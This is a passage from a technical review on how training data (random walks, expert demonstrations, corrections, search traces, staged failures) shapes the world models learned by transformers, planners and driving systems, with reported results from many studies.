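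By 0.1 billion tokens, however, the full set of legal turns was readable from the small network for 87% of intersections, compared with 18.1% for the fully trained shortest-path model. The small network's better map didn't immediately lead to better navigation. At 0.66 billion tokens, only 48.5% of its journeys between random points avoided illegal turns, compared with 74.7% for the noisy shortest-path model.

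The difference in starting points remains, and so does the same problem as in the board games, because random walks differ from efficient routes in both skill and diversity.

### The goal compass

All three models learned to track the direction of the destination. Beckmann and colleagues call this representation a *goal compass*. It is a two-dimensional plane in the activations where the angle corresponds to the bearing from the taxi to its destination.

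When they set this angle by hand, the taxi followed the chosen direction. The typical error was 25.8° for the shortest-path model, 23.2° for the noisy one and 18.1° for the random-walk model, compared with about 90° for guessing. Removing the compass from the random-walk model cut its success on distant journeys from 94% to 23%, but over 99% of its turns remained legal. Heading towards a destination and keeping to real streets therefore depend on partly separate mechanisms.

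This may be how the shortest-path models navigate so well with such poor maps. Nearly every efficient route gives evidence about which way to head, and a model can combine that evidence with familiar sequences of turns. Those sequences no longer help after a detour.

### Interference between stored intersections

Beckmann and colleagues trace the random-walk model's mistakes to *superposition*, the overlapping storage of different intersections in its map. The model's activations at each step are a list of 1,600 numbers, but the directions that represent more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions. They can't all be at right angles, so the record of one intersection also partly activates others.

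The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is about 48°, which has a cosine of about 0.67. If the model records the true position with a strength of 360, the neighbour gets a reading of about 240 and the true intersection leads by 120. If the strength falls to 171, the lead shrinks to 57, which is similar to the typical background noise in these readings. With thousands of other intersections in competition, one of them can then easily come out ahead. (The strengths are medians that the researchers measured in harmless mix-ups and in the most severe failures.)

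Most mix-ups are harmless because the model tends to store intersections with the same legal turns close together, so its next turn is usually still possible. It also uses its record of the last several positions to infer the current one, which often corrects the mistake a move later. But when the signal is very weak, the model may confuse intersections with different legal turns and produce a turn onto a street that doesn't exist.

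The signal weakens most when the taxi has driven a long way and still has far to go. This situation is rare in the training data because a random walk's destination is typically only nine moves from its start. Moments with at least 60 moves behind the taxi and 20 ahead made up 0.1% of moments in ordinary random-walk rides but 5.4% in journeys between random points, where they accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. Random data therefore also have off-path states.

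Several interventions support this explanation. Weakening the position signal and adding noise caused illegal turns in states where the model had worked normally. When a wrong intersection had taken over but still overlapped with the true one, clearing the noise cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80%. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's direction after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in a severe detour test rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so other problems probably remain.

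They also found that the compression test is a poor measure of whether a model recognises the same place twice. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including 94 that failed the test, the random-walk model located the taxi correctly after both routes. Moving only the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, because longer continuations gave the model more chances to make a mistake. The test can also score a model too highly, since a model can pass by making the same mistakes after both routes. An early copy of the small network scored 0.40 when only 1.8% of its journeys stayed on real streets.

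### Changing the training objective

A transformer can look back at every earlier turn, so predicting the next one gives it little reason to keep a compact record of where the taxi is now. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a reason. They train a second, much smaller network p to predict the transformer's next set of final-layer activations from its current ones and the next turn:

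ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁),

where hₜ is the current activations and xₜ₊₁ the next turn. The training loss adds a penalty for the difference between ĥₜ₊₁ and the actual hₜ₊₁, and another for the difference between the turns they predict. Because the small network can't look back at earlier turns, hₜ has to contain whatever is needed to update it. They prove that if the transformer predicts every next turn perfectly and the small network predicts every next hₜ perfectly, hₜ contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. During use, the small network is not needed.

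They trained transformers of the same size on the same random walks with different objectives:

| Measure | Next turn only | Several turns ahead | Next activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the activations | 160 | 58 | 53 |

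Training objectives therefore matter even when the data stay the same. Predicting several turns ahead improved performance under detours as much as predicting activations did. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original study's, because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one and tested on shorter journeys.

Beckmann and colleagues found a clearer improvement inside the network. Street probes were 94.8% accurate on the transformer trained to predict its next activations, compared with 81.9% on a same-sized transformer trained only on next turns. The first transformer also lost track of the taxi's position less than half as often. Both encoded nearly every intersection reliably.

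A better training objective has so far helped a model trained on efficient routes less than random-walk data has. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* used the shortest-path data and trained a network to predict eight turns ahead while matching its own later activations. Compression was 0.14, compared with 0.11 under ordinary training, and distinction recall stayed at about 0.2. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%, far below the 99% that Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model achieved with ordinary training.

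## Planning models trained on optimal solutions or exploratory ones

Many of the comparisons in games and navigation used networks that had trained on very different amounts of data. Several planning experiments deliberately vary the source of the data and keep more of the other conditions the same. They suggest that, roughly, a model learns what to do on the path to a goal from expert data and what is possible off that path from exploratory data. But training on exploratory data did not work better in every test, and one of the best-known results in its favour looks weaker when both models get the same amount of computation.

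### Stacking blocks and delivering packages

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Google language model on written plans in two domains. In Blocksworld, a robot arm moves three to five blocks, one at a time, to build a given stack. In Logistics, a plane carries three or four packages between cities. The model receives the goal and the starting facts, such as which block is on which, and has to write the whole plan. An action is valid only if certain facts hold. For example, the arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on the block.

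The training plans came from three sources:

- **Optimal plans.** A standard planning program solved randomly generated problems.
- **Random walks.** A program took a few random valid actions, and the state it reached became the goal.
- **Random walks without repeats.** The program worked in the same way but excluded any action that led back to a state it had already visited.

All three sources contain only valid actions, and every plan reaches its stated goal. A random walk whose end point is set as the goal is therefore a kind of demonstration, though it often takes an indirect route.

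Emami and colleagues cut the random-walk datasets to the same number of plans as the optimal datasets, which was 21,851 for Blocksworld and about 16,200 for Logistics. This matched the datasets much more closely than in the street-map study, but not completely. The plans could still differ in length, and before the cut the random walks had far more distinct goals (1,013 against 500 in Blocksworld, and about 3,000 against 320 in Logistics).

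All the models reached the goal at least 97% of the time on new problems the same size as those used in training, so planning success alone was not enough to tell them apart.

### Valid actions in the activations and in the output

To test what the models had learned about the rules, Emami and colleagues had each one write a plan, stopped at a random step, and appended every possible next action, valid or not. A linear probe then had to tell the valid actions from the invalid ones by the model's activations. Its score approached 1, the maximum, for all three data sources. (A probe that called every action invalid would have scored 0.)

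They report results from probes for individual facts only for the models trained on random walks. These probes could tell perfectly whether the arm was empty, but often failed to identify which block was on top of which. They suggest this may be partly because some facts are rarely true, which makes probes for them harder to train. They did not test whether the models use any of this information when they plan.

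Another test used the models' output probabilities. A model passed the test for a given plan only if it gave every valid next action a higher average probability than every invalid one.

| Plans passed | Random walks | Random walks without repeats | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 80% | 36% | 9% |
| Logistics | 82% | 33% | 4% |

In the models trained on optimal plans, the activations separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly, but the outputs barely distinguished them. This is partly because the models, like the championship Othello network, had learned to favor good actions.

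The middle column supports this explanation. Every action in Blocksworld has an opposite. After the arm picks up a block from the table, putting it straight back is valid, but this never happens in a walk without repeats. A model that copied those walks perfectly would give that action zero probability, and a model fails the test if it ranks even one valid action below an invalid one. So the drop from 80% to 36% may reflect what the walks left out more than a failure to learn the rules.

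### Where random walks did not win

Emami and colleagues then gave the Blocksworld models 261 problems with six to ten blocks, more than any in their training data.

| Blocks | Goal reached: random walks | Without repeats | Optimal | Whole plan valid: random walks | Without repeats | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 53% | 59% | 72% | 53% | 64% |
| 7 | 0% | 28% | 31% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
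| 8 | 0% | 6% | 14% | 55% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 51% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 58% | 4% | 10% |

The models trained on plain random walks never reached a goal. They wrote the most valid plans, but this is weak evidence that they had learned the rules better, since a plan that stops early has fewer actions that could break a rule. Their output probabilities also no longer separated valid from invalid actions on these problems, although the probes still scored well.

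Training on random walks produced the best map of Manhattan, but here it prepared the models worst for harder problems. Random actions also did worse in a test with the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. One reason is that a random walk keeps returning to earlier states. In a sample of longer walks, the number of different states in a typical plan was 80% of the plan's length, and in the worst plan it was 40%. Preventing repeats raised the success rate with six blocks from 0% to 53%.

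Emami and colleagues conclude that better exploration makes the models more robust. Training on walks without repeats did produce more robust models than training on plain walks, but training on optimal plans worked at least as well as either. Results varied widely between training runs (the 59% has a standard deviation of 27 points), so the small lead of optimal plans over walks without repeats may be due to chance.

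Training on optimal plans also worked better in Logistics when the models had to write out the full state after every action. With the matched datasets, the model trained on optimal plans reached 98% of goals, compared with 5% for random walks and 2% for walks without repeats. Restoring some of the discarded random plans raised the average to 97% for models that wrote out states, so models trained on random plans seem to have needed more data for this task.

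### A novice corrected by an expert

Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, used mistakes made by a novice who is trying to reach the goal but doesn't know about the hazards, which is more realistic than using a random walk.

The environment is a 20-by-20 grid with one to four rectangular patches of penalty cells. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, entering a penalty cell loses 20, and entering any other cell loses 1. The expert takes the route with the highest total score. The novice takes the route that would be best if there were no penalty cells. If the novice spends two moves in a row in penalty cells, the expert takes over and finishes the journey.

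Yu and colleagues made ten such grids. For each one, they trained one small transformer on 100,000 journeys by the expert alone and another on 100,000 journeys by the novice with corrections. The transformers received no map, only the start, the goal and the sequence of cells and moves. No training journey began or ended in a costly cell. Yu and colleagues then tested the models on new pairs of starting points and goals:

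- **Safe journeys.** The novice's route happened to avoid trouble, and both kinds of model did well.
- **Hazardous journeys.** The direct route crossed costly cells. The expert-only models usually went round them, while the models trained on corrections found valid routes but went straight through.
- **Recovery journeys.** The start was in a costly cell. The expert-only models failed to produce valid routes. The models trained on corrections often reached the goal, sometimes by the best route.

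The expert-only failure is an extreme case of missing coverage. Each cell has its own arbitrary symbol, and the expert avoids costly cells, so the model had almost no information about what the symbols for those cells meant or which cells were next to them. A person who had seen only the expert's routes could guess where the missing cells were from the shape of the grid, but the model had no picture of a grid.

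The models trained on corrections learned to leave costly cells because the expert's corrections showed how, but they also copied the novice's moves into those cells. Unlike in DAgger, they were trained to imitate both the mistake and the recovery.

### Labels for who acted

Yu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a symbol for "novice" or "expert" at the start of each journey, and an "expert" symbol wherever the expert took over. The symbols had no preset meaning for the model. They mixed corrected journeys with expert-only ones in various proportions. To request a route for a hazardous journey, they gave the model the start, the goal and the "expert" symbol.

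When 500 of the 100,000 journeys (0.5%) were expert-only, the labelled models found the optimal route about 30% of the time, while the unlabelled models almost never did. The unlabelled models' success rose only in proportion to the share of expert-only journeys, presumably because no label indicated whose behaviour to produce.

The labelled models were trained on more expert behaviour than the 0.5% figure suggests, because every correction ends with a stretch of expert driving towards the goal. Yu and colleagues tested how much those stretches mattered by replacing the corrected journeys with uncorrected novice ones. The models trained with corrections did better when expert-only journeys made up 5% of the data or less, but above 5% the corrections made no difference. At 0.5%, the models trained with corrections still did better when the two datasets had the same total length.

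Models can also become dependent on labels. Those trained with every example labelled failed completely when the request lacked the "expert" symbol. When Yu and colleagues hid some of the labels during training, the resulting models did as well without the symbol as models trained without labels, and they still did better when given it.

Robotics researchers have tried similar labels on a larger scale. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model with about 5 billion parameters on recordings that included failures and clumsy demonstrations. They labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At test time, they asked the model for fast, high-quality behaviour without mistakes.

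For folding laundry, they compared models trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the demonstrations. Performance kept improving as lower-quality data was added with labels, but could get worse without them. They also found that removing the 20% of their full dataset with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. This is one of the few comparisons that vary the diversity of the data while keeping the quantity fixed.

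The gains from quality labels may be smaller elsewhere. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on three robot models, using the same 5,000 human demonstrations and the same training budget for each comparison. Labels for whole demonstrations raised average success over plain behaviour cloning for all three models, but only six of nine training runs improved. On a real robot, success was 32.5% with labels and 31.7% without, a difference of two attempts in 240.

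Yan and colleagues scored demonstrations by how steadily they made progress, and acknowledge that this may undervalue recoveries. That seems a serious drawback if the aim is to learn about off-path states. A novice who goes wrong and gets back on course makes poor progress, but in the grid experiment such recoveries taught the models to escape.

Researchers have also applied the method to language models. *Introspective X Training* (2026) puts a quality label or a written critique before each training document. When nobody has rated the data, *REALM* (2026) estimates each annotator's expertise from their identity and answers, treating each answer as a mixture of the best prediction and a random guess.

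### Learning from a search with its mistakes

A solution to a puzzle usually leaves out the attempts that failed. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether a language model learns more when its training examples include those attempts. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, one can add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract 80 from 98.

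"Stream of Search" compares two 250-million-parameter models trained from scratch on the same 500,000 puzzles. One saw only a correct solution to each puzzle. The other saw written records of search programs attempting the puzzles, including dead ends and backtracking. The programs failed on 43% of the puzzles, so this model saw only about 285,000 correct solutions. After the same number of training updates, the search-trained model solved 51.27% of new puzzles and the solution-only model solved 25.73%.

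Gandhi and colleagues argue that the search-trained model had learned an internal world model, because it worked out the result of each step itself, with about two arithmetic errors per search. But correct solutions also contain correct arithmetic, so the search records mainly add information about how to recognise a dead end and where to go next.

The model also improved when it was trained further on its own correct searches or with reinforcement learning, which favours attempts that earn a reward. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles on which the original searches had failed, and about 4% of puzzles that none of the 12 search strategies could solve.

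The main comparison is uneven in two ways. Search records are longer than solutions, so the search-trained model was trained on more text in the same number of updates. Its answers could also include many combinations and count as correct if one of them worked, while the solution-only model had one attempt.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, corrected for the extra attempts by giving solution-only models many independent tries with the same total computation. In Countdown, the solution-only model then won at every budget. In Sudoku, which needs a much deeper search, the search-trained model won. Part of the original gap in Countdown therefore probably came from having more attempts, not from better knowledge of the puzzle. (Taking the best of many attempts does require a way to check answers, which is easy for both puzzles but not for many real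 tasks.)

Qin and colleagues also found that search records can be narrow demonstrations. The search-trained Countdown model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program it copied, and a larger model did no better. The solution-only model found more efficient methods of its own and improved with size. Reinforcement learning partly reversed the search-trained model's disadvantage, raising its accuracy to nearly 70%, above the program's 57%. It also made the solution-only model much better at its first attempt, but the model's attempts became less varied, so extra attempts helped it less.

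The form of the search record also affects how well a model plans. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained small transformers to find the shortest path through a network of points. Some were trained on records of an efficient method that works through the network layer by layer, and others on records of a method that follows one path to the end and then backtracks. With the same amount of training text, the models trained on backtracking did better on new networks, even though their text contained about a third fewer examples.

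Lengthening the efficient records by repeating steps did not help, and records that explored in a random order gave the worst results. Alberghi and colleagues suggest that orderly backtracking is easier to predict one step at a time. If so, some of the benefit of search records comes from how easy they are to learn and has little to do with coverage. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for logical proofs. Records of searches without a guiding estimate gave the best accuracy on a task with many possible steps, while records of guided searches did better on a smaller task.

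Optimal solutions remain useful to a model that has learned to search. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) took a model's failed Countdown searches, inserted a correct step, and let the model continue. Training on the successful results raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, or by 20 when they also used reinforcement learning.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) uses a proof to show why correct solutions alone may not teach a model to backtrack, even if it starts with an accurate record of which roads on a map connect. The map has a fork with W branches. Each branch is a chain of K pairs of places, and L parallel roads join the two places in each pair. The model trains only on shortest routes, which never go backwards.

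When this model enters the wrong branch, it has to cross all K pairs again to get out. After crossing each pair, it faces one road towards the exit and L roads back towards the dead end. Training has not changed its choice there, so it heads for the exit with probability 1/(L + 1). The expected time to reach the target grows as WL^K, compared with WK for a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. With three branches (W = 3), three pairs (K = 3) and five parallel roads (L = 5), these expressions equal 375 and 9.

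The model in the proof is very simple and chooses each move without considering the target, so the numbers don't apply to real language models. But training a fresh copy on the successful model's routes, including the wrong turns, was enough to teach it to retreat efficiently.

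## Driving models trained on competent driving

Some driving systems contain a separate predictor, called a driving world model, that takes a camera image and a proposed path for the car and generates a video of the next few seconds. A planner can use it to compare several paths before choosing one. The comparison is only useful if the model correctly predicts what would happen on paths that a good driver would avoid.

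Logs of competent driving contain dangerous situations, but these almost always end safely because somebody brakes or swerves in time. A model trained on the logs therefore learns what follows danger almost entirely from cases where nobody crashed. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this survivorship bias.

### How a planner picks the dangerous manoeuvre

Suppose a car is behind a parked lorry, and the planner can either wait or pull out into the oncoming lane. Waiting is worth 5 points. Pulling out is worth 10 points if it succeeds and −100 if it ends in a crash. With the current gap, pulling out would end in a crash three times in ten, so its true value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23.

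The drivers in the training log pulled out only when they had plenty of room, so the model has almost no examples of this manoeuvre going wrong. If it predicts only a tenth of the crashes, it estimates the risk at 3% and the value at 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7. The planner pulls out because 6.7 is greater than 5.

Choosing the highest prediction favours overrated manoeuvres even when the model has no overall bias. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, write the predicted value of a manoeuvre a as J(a) and its true value as J*(a), so the error is e(a) = J(a) − J*(a). Let â be the manoeuvre the planner chooses and a* the one that is really best. Since J(â) is at least as high as J(a*),

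J*(a*) − J*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a*).

The left side is the planner's loss from its choice. If the errors average zero for every fixed manoeuvre, e(a*) averages zero, so the planner must on average overrate its choice by at least as much as it loses. With 100 equally good manoeuvres and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest prediction is about 2.5 too high on average. A wider search gives the planner more chances to find an overrated manoeuvre. Survivorship bias adds to the problem by making dangerous manoeuvres look better than they are.

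### Crashes half a second away

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested two published models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings in which the car with the camera crashed. Each model received one frame from about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before the impact and the path the car took, but no information about how anyone else would move. People judged whether each generated video contained a collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

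Even half a second before impact, Vista predicted a collision in only 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%. With so little time left, uncertainty about the future can't be the main reason for the missed collisions.

Most often, the car in the video left the path given to the model, for example by slowing or stopping. In other videos, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. These two failures accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes for both models. Sometimes the other road user changed course or vanished.

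Drivers in the logs nearly always brake before hitting something, so leaving the path is unsurprising. The models receive the action as an input, but they have probably learned to link danger with braking so strongly that they predict what drivers usually do instead of the consequences of the action they were given.

### Adding accident videos

The same study trained a new model on 7,700 clips of ordinary driving and 7,939 clips from accident videos, of which 6,194 contained a crash. The training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image showing other road users. The new model predicted a collision in 86% of the scenes half a second before impact.

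The accident videos probably explain much of this improvement, but the comparison is with other teams' released models, not with the same model trained without those videos. The test scenes also came from the same collection as the accident videos, so the new model was more familiar with that kind of footage.

A model trained on so many crashes might also predict crashes that would not happen. On 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, the new model's false-collision rate was 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from another dataset, all the models had rates of 1% or less.

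Even a low false-collision rate matters because real crashes are rare. Suppose one moment in 1,000 comes just before a crash. If a model predicts 86% of crashes and has an 8% false-collision rate, only one in 94 of its predicted crashes would be real. With a 1% false-collision rate, one in 13 would be real. Some false crashes are tolerable if they affect all of a planner's options equally, but the planner will drive badly if they make a safe path look worse than a dangerous one.

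The study also used the models to choose between paths. In 200 difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, two driving policies each proposed a path, and only one path succeeded. Choosing with the new model gave a driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 using Vista and 0.959 for always picking the better path.

One test used images from a real van to choose between driving on and braking for a pedestrian dummy. Before the dummy started to cross, Vista led to the right choice every time and the new model did so 90% of the time. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model led to braking every time, while Vista did so only 30% of the time. The test included only six crossings. The new model also takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too slow for driving a car.

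### Replaying traffic around an untried manoeuvre

Another approach is to calculate the outcomes of untried manoeuvres, which requires an assumption because logs alone can't determine them. Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, assumed that the car's actions don't affect the rest of the world, so other vehicles and pedestrians always follow their recorded paths. The only thing left to learn is how the car itself responds to its controls, and 2,400 frames of random steering, throttle and braking in the CARLA driving simulator were enough for this.

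At each recorded moment, they worked backwards from the end of the log to find the value of the car being in any nearby position, direction and speed:

V_t(s) = max over a of [r_t(s, a) + γV_{t+1}(s′)].

Here, s is the car's own state, s′ is its state after action a, r_t is the reward given the recorded traffic at time t, and γ discounts later rewards. They used these values to train a policy that drives from camera images. The policy could learn to recover from positions the recorded car had never been in. Its driving score of 31.4 out of 100 was the highest on the CARLA leaderboard at the time. The previous leader had scored 25.0 using 40 times as much data.

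Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is false. If a recorded vehicle slowed down to let the driver merge, it slows down in the replay even when the car stays in its lane. If the driver never tried to merge, no vehicle in the replay makes room when the car tries to. So the method can still misjudge manoeuvres whose success depends on how other people react.

### Learning from other drivers' failures

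SAFER obtains the missing outcomes by having worse drivers fail in the CARLA simulator. Of its roughly 22 million recorded steps, an expert program drove 10 million, and 13 partly trained versions of a similar program drove another 10 million with random noise added to some of their actions. The remaining 2 million came from the expert with added noise and scripted mistakes, such as braking late for a hazard while it was still possible to stop. The partly trained drivers had 28,629 collisions, compared with 1,669 in the same amount of ordinary expert driving.

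As in DAgger, the expert also labelled every state with the action it would have taken. Qu and colleagues trained a model on this data to predict the next 1.6 seconds, including the probability of a collision. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a predictor can learn that braking leads to crashes, which is a form of causal confusion. To guard against this, the team penalised the predictor in training whenever harder braking raised its estimate of the risk.

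They tested several versions on 76 routes, with an overhead view of the road instead of camera images:

| Version | Driving score | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert's labels | 0.647 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Planning with the model | 0.620 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 5.7 |
| Adding a penalty for collision risk | 0.702 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 4.3 |
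| Adding training on the planner's own driving | 0.768 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 1.3 |
| Retraining with more staged failures | 0.801 | 5.5 | 16.0 | 1.6 |

Planning with the model did not significantly change the driving score by itself, and the planner ran more red lights than the clone, perhaps because it was exploiting errors in the model's predictions. Training on the planner's own driving helped in the towns where it had driven, but not in the two towns left out of the training data. The last increase in the driving score is not statistically significant, but the reduction in infractions is.

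None of these versions trained on expert driving alone, so the table doesn't show how much the staged failures contributed. A comparison on the same recordings suggests that the expert's labels may not be essential. DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a learned world model, scored 0.82 without the labels, not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80. It also had fewer pedestrian collisions, at 1.1 per 100 km. But TD-MPC2, a planning method, scored only 0.43, so broad data don't guarantee good driving.

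In MetaDrive, another simulator, SAFER earned the highest reward of the methods compared, but it crashed in 31.4% of the scenarios with a deliberately dangerous opponent. The safest method crashed in 25.1% of them.

### Whose trajectories the test uses

The version of SAFER's risk predictor trained only on recordings predicted collisions in its training data much better than those that occurred when the final system drove by itself. In a sample of the recorded collisions, it gave a collision probability above 0.5 in 95–97% of cases from one second before impact, with no false alarms in 4,500 ordinary decisions. When the final system drove by itself, it had 68 collisions while moving, and the median predicted probability stayed below 0.02 right up to the impact.

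Selection probably explains much of this drop. The planner avoids manoeuvres with a high predicted risk, so its remaining crashes are mostly ones the predictor missed. The predictor was still useful, since its risk estimate was higher just before impact than in an ordinary stretch of driving in about 95% of paired comparisons.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, checked how much such results depend on whose trajectories the test uses. They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple control tasks. These latent world models predict changes in a compressed internal state instead of generating images. The researchers compared the state each model predicted several steps ahead with the one it computed from what actually happened. When working from images, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards despite poor predictions.

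The main test used random actions, so the poor predictions might have come only from unfamiliar states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore repeated it with trajectories from each model's own controller. Their main conclusions held, and scores were the same or lower in every case but one. The exception was LeWM on a simulated reaching arm controlled from images. Its accuracy collapsed within a few steps on random trajectories but levelled off near 0.7 on those from its own controller, so testing it only on its own behaviour would have hidden the collapse.

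Lower scores on a model's own trajectories don't necessarily mean larger errors. The score is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the states, and good control usually keeps states within a narrow range. A mean squared error of 1 gives a score of 0.9 if the variance is 10, but only 0.5 if it is 2. The check also changed only the test data, so it doesn't show how training on expert or random trajectories would affect the models.

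### Sudden hazards after imitation and reinforcement learning

Many driving policies choose a path without comparing predicted outcomes, and can fail when something unexpected appears. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, at points the recorded car would have reached within two seconds. They measured how much more often each policy's plans were safe when the object was in view than when it wasn't.

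They tested six policies, four built on vision-language models and two on video generators. For the four trained on NAVSIM, the increase was at most six percentage points. The best result was about 36 points, and even then 62% of the plans were unsafe. The two policies built on video generators were about as unresponsive as the others trained on NAVSIM, which fits Yu's argument that predicting a future before copying the expert doesn't by itself improve judgement about untried actions.

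Two of the policies had saved versions from different stages of training. These are the increases in safe plans, in percentage points, when the car was travelling below 20 km/h and would reach the object in two seconds:

| Policy and latest training stage | Ordinary driving score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language-model fine-tuning | 84.1 | 2.38 | 4.99 | 10.39 |
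| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 4.88 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 3.29 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 6.13 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 4.14 |

Reinforcement learning did not fill the gaps left by imitation, even though it lets a policy try actions of its own. Both policies trained on scenes that rarely contained emergencies, and their reactions to emergencies weakened as their ordinary driving scores rose.

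This doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the training objective also changed between stages and ReCogDrive's first version had a different output component. Some of the differences are small, and the test scores a single four-second plan, whereas a car on the road would keep replanning.

Theodoridis and colleagues also found that adding hazards to reinforcement learning might not be enough. They had the imitation-trained ReCogDrive produce 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes. The reinforcement learning method compares the rewards of plans for the same scene, so it learns nothing when they are all equal. Only 26.3% of the scenes gave any learning signal, and only 1.3% would have reinforced a safe plan, because ReCogDrive so rarely braked hard.

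Supplying the right response worked much better. They inserted hazards into 1,957 training scenes and calculated a braking plan for each, with constant deceleration

min(v²/(2d), 8 m/s²),

where v is the car's speed and d is the distance to a point one metre short of the object. At 20 km/h with d = 5 metres, this is about 3.1 m/s². They mixed in as many examples with the object beside the path, and as many unedited ones, so that the policy wouldn't learn to brake for everything.

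After only 276 training updates, seeing the object increased the share of safe plans by 41.4 points, compared with 0.5 points before the updates. The ordinary driving score barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0. The policy also reacted to animals, which the added examples did not include. In unedited images of real cars ahead, where the researchers changed only the speed given to the policy, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

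Training on the hazardous examples updated only the part of ReCogDrive that produces actions, so the frozen vision-language part must already have contained usable information about obstacles. Like the Mario clone stuck in front of an obstacle that its input described, the policy seems to have lacked the right response more than information about its surroundings. This is better evidence about training data than the comparison of stages, because fewer than 12,000 hazardous examples taught the policy something that ordinary driving data had not. But the examples included the correct action as well as the hazard, so they don't show that the policy could have learned to brake from crashes alone.

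## Combining skilled and exploratory data

The braking examples that fixed ReCogDrive's reactions were few, but each showed a situation that matters for safe driving. A far more varied dataset can still contain little of what a driver needs. For example, the coin-tosser's trips on the five-junction road are varied but seldom reach the far end.

### Coverage for a particular policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this kind of gap with the *single-policy concentrability coefficient*. Let d(s, a) be the share of a policy's decisions that consist of taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the same pair's share of the dataset. The coefficient C is the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs. (Their version gives later decisions less weight, which the example here ignores.)

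The expert makes five decisions per trip, so going forward at junction 5 is a fifth of them. The coin-tosser makes about 1.94 decisions per trip and goes forward at junction 5 once in 32 trips, so the same pair is about 1.6% of that dataset. The coefficient for the expert's policy is therefore about 12.4. (Counting visits per trip instead of per decision gives 32.) The four imaginary drivers' data compare as follows:

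| Source of data | C for driving to the far end | C for turning off at junction 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | infinite |
| Learner | 1.4 | 41 |
| Taxi driver | 4 | 20 |
| Coin-tosser | 12.4 | 3.9 |

The expert's data are ideal for one purpose and useless for the other. The coin-tosser's data are usable for both only because the road is short. With 20 junctions, the coin-tosser's coefficient for reaching the far end would be about 105,000.

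The coefficient C matters most for *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a fixed set of recordings that include rewards. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the performance gap between one such method and the best policy shrinks roughly as √(C/N), where N is the number of recorded decisions. Tripling C therefore triples the data needed for the same guarantee. When C is very close to 1, the gap shrinks faster, as 1/N.

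They also show when copying can fail in a problem with only one decision, where C is one divided by the best action's share of the data. If that share is above half, a learner can copy the most common action, and its expected loss falls exponentially as the data grow. If the share is below half, copying can fail however much data there is.

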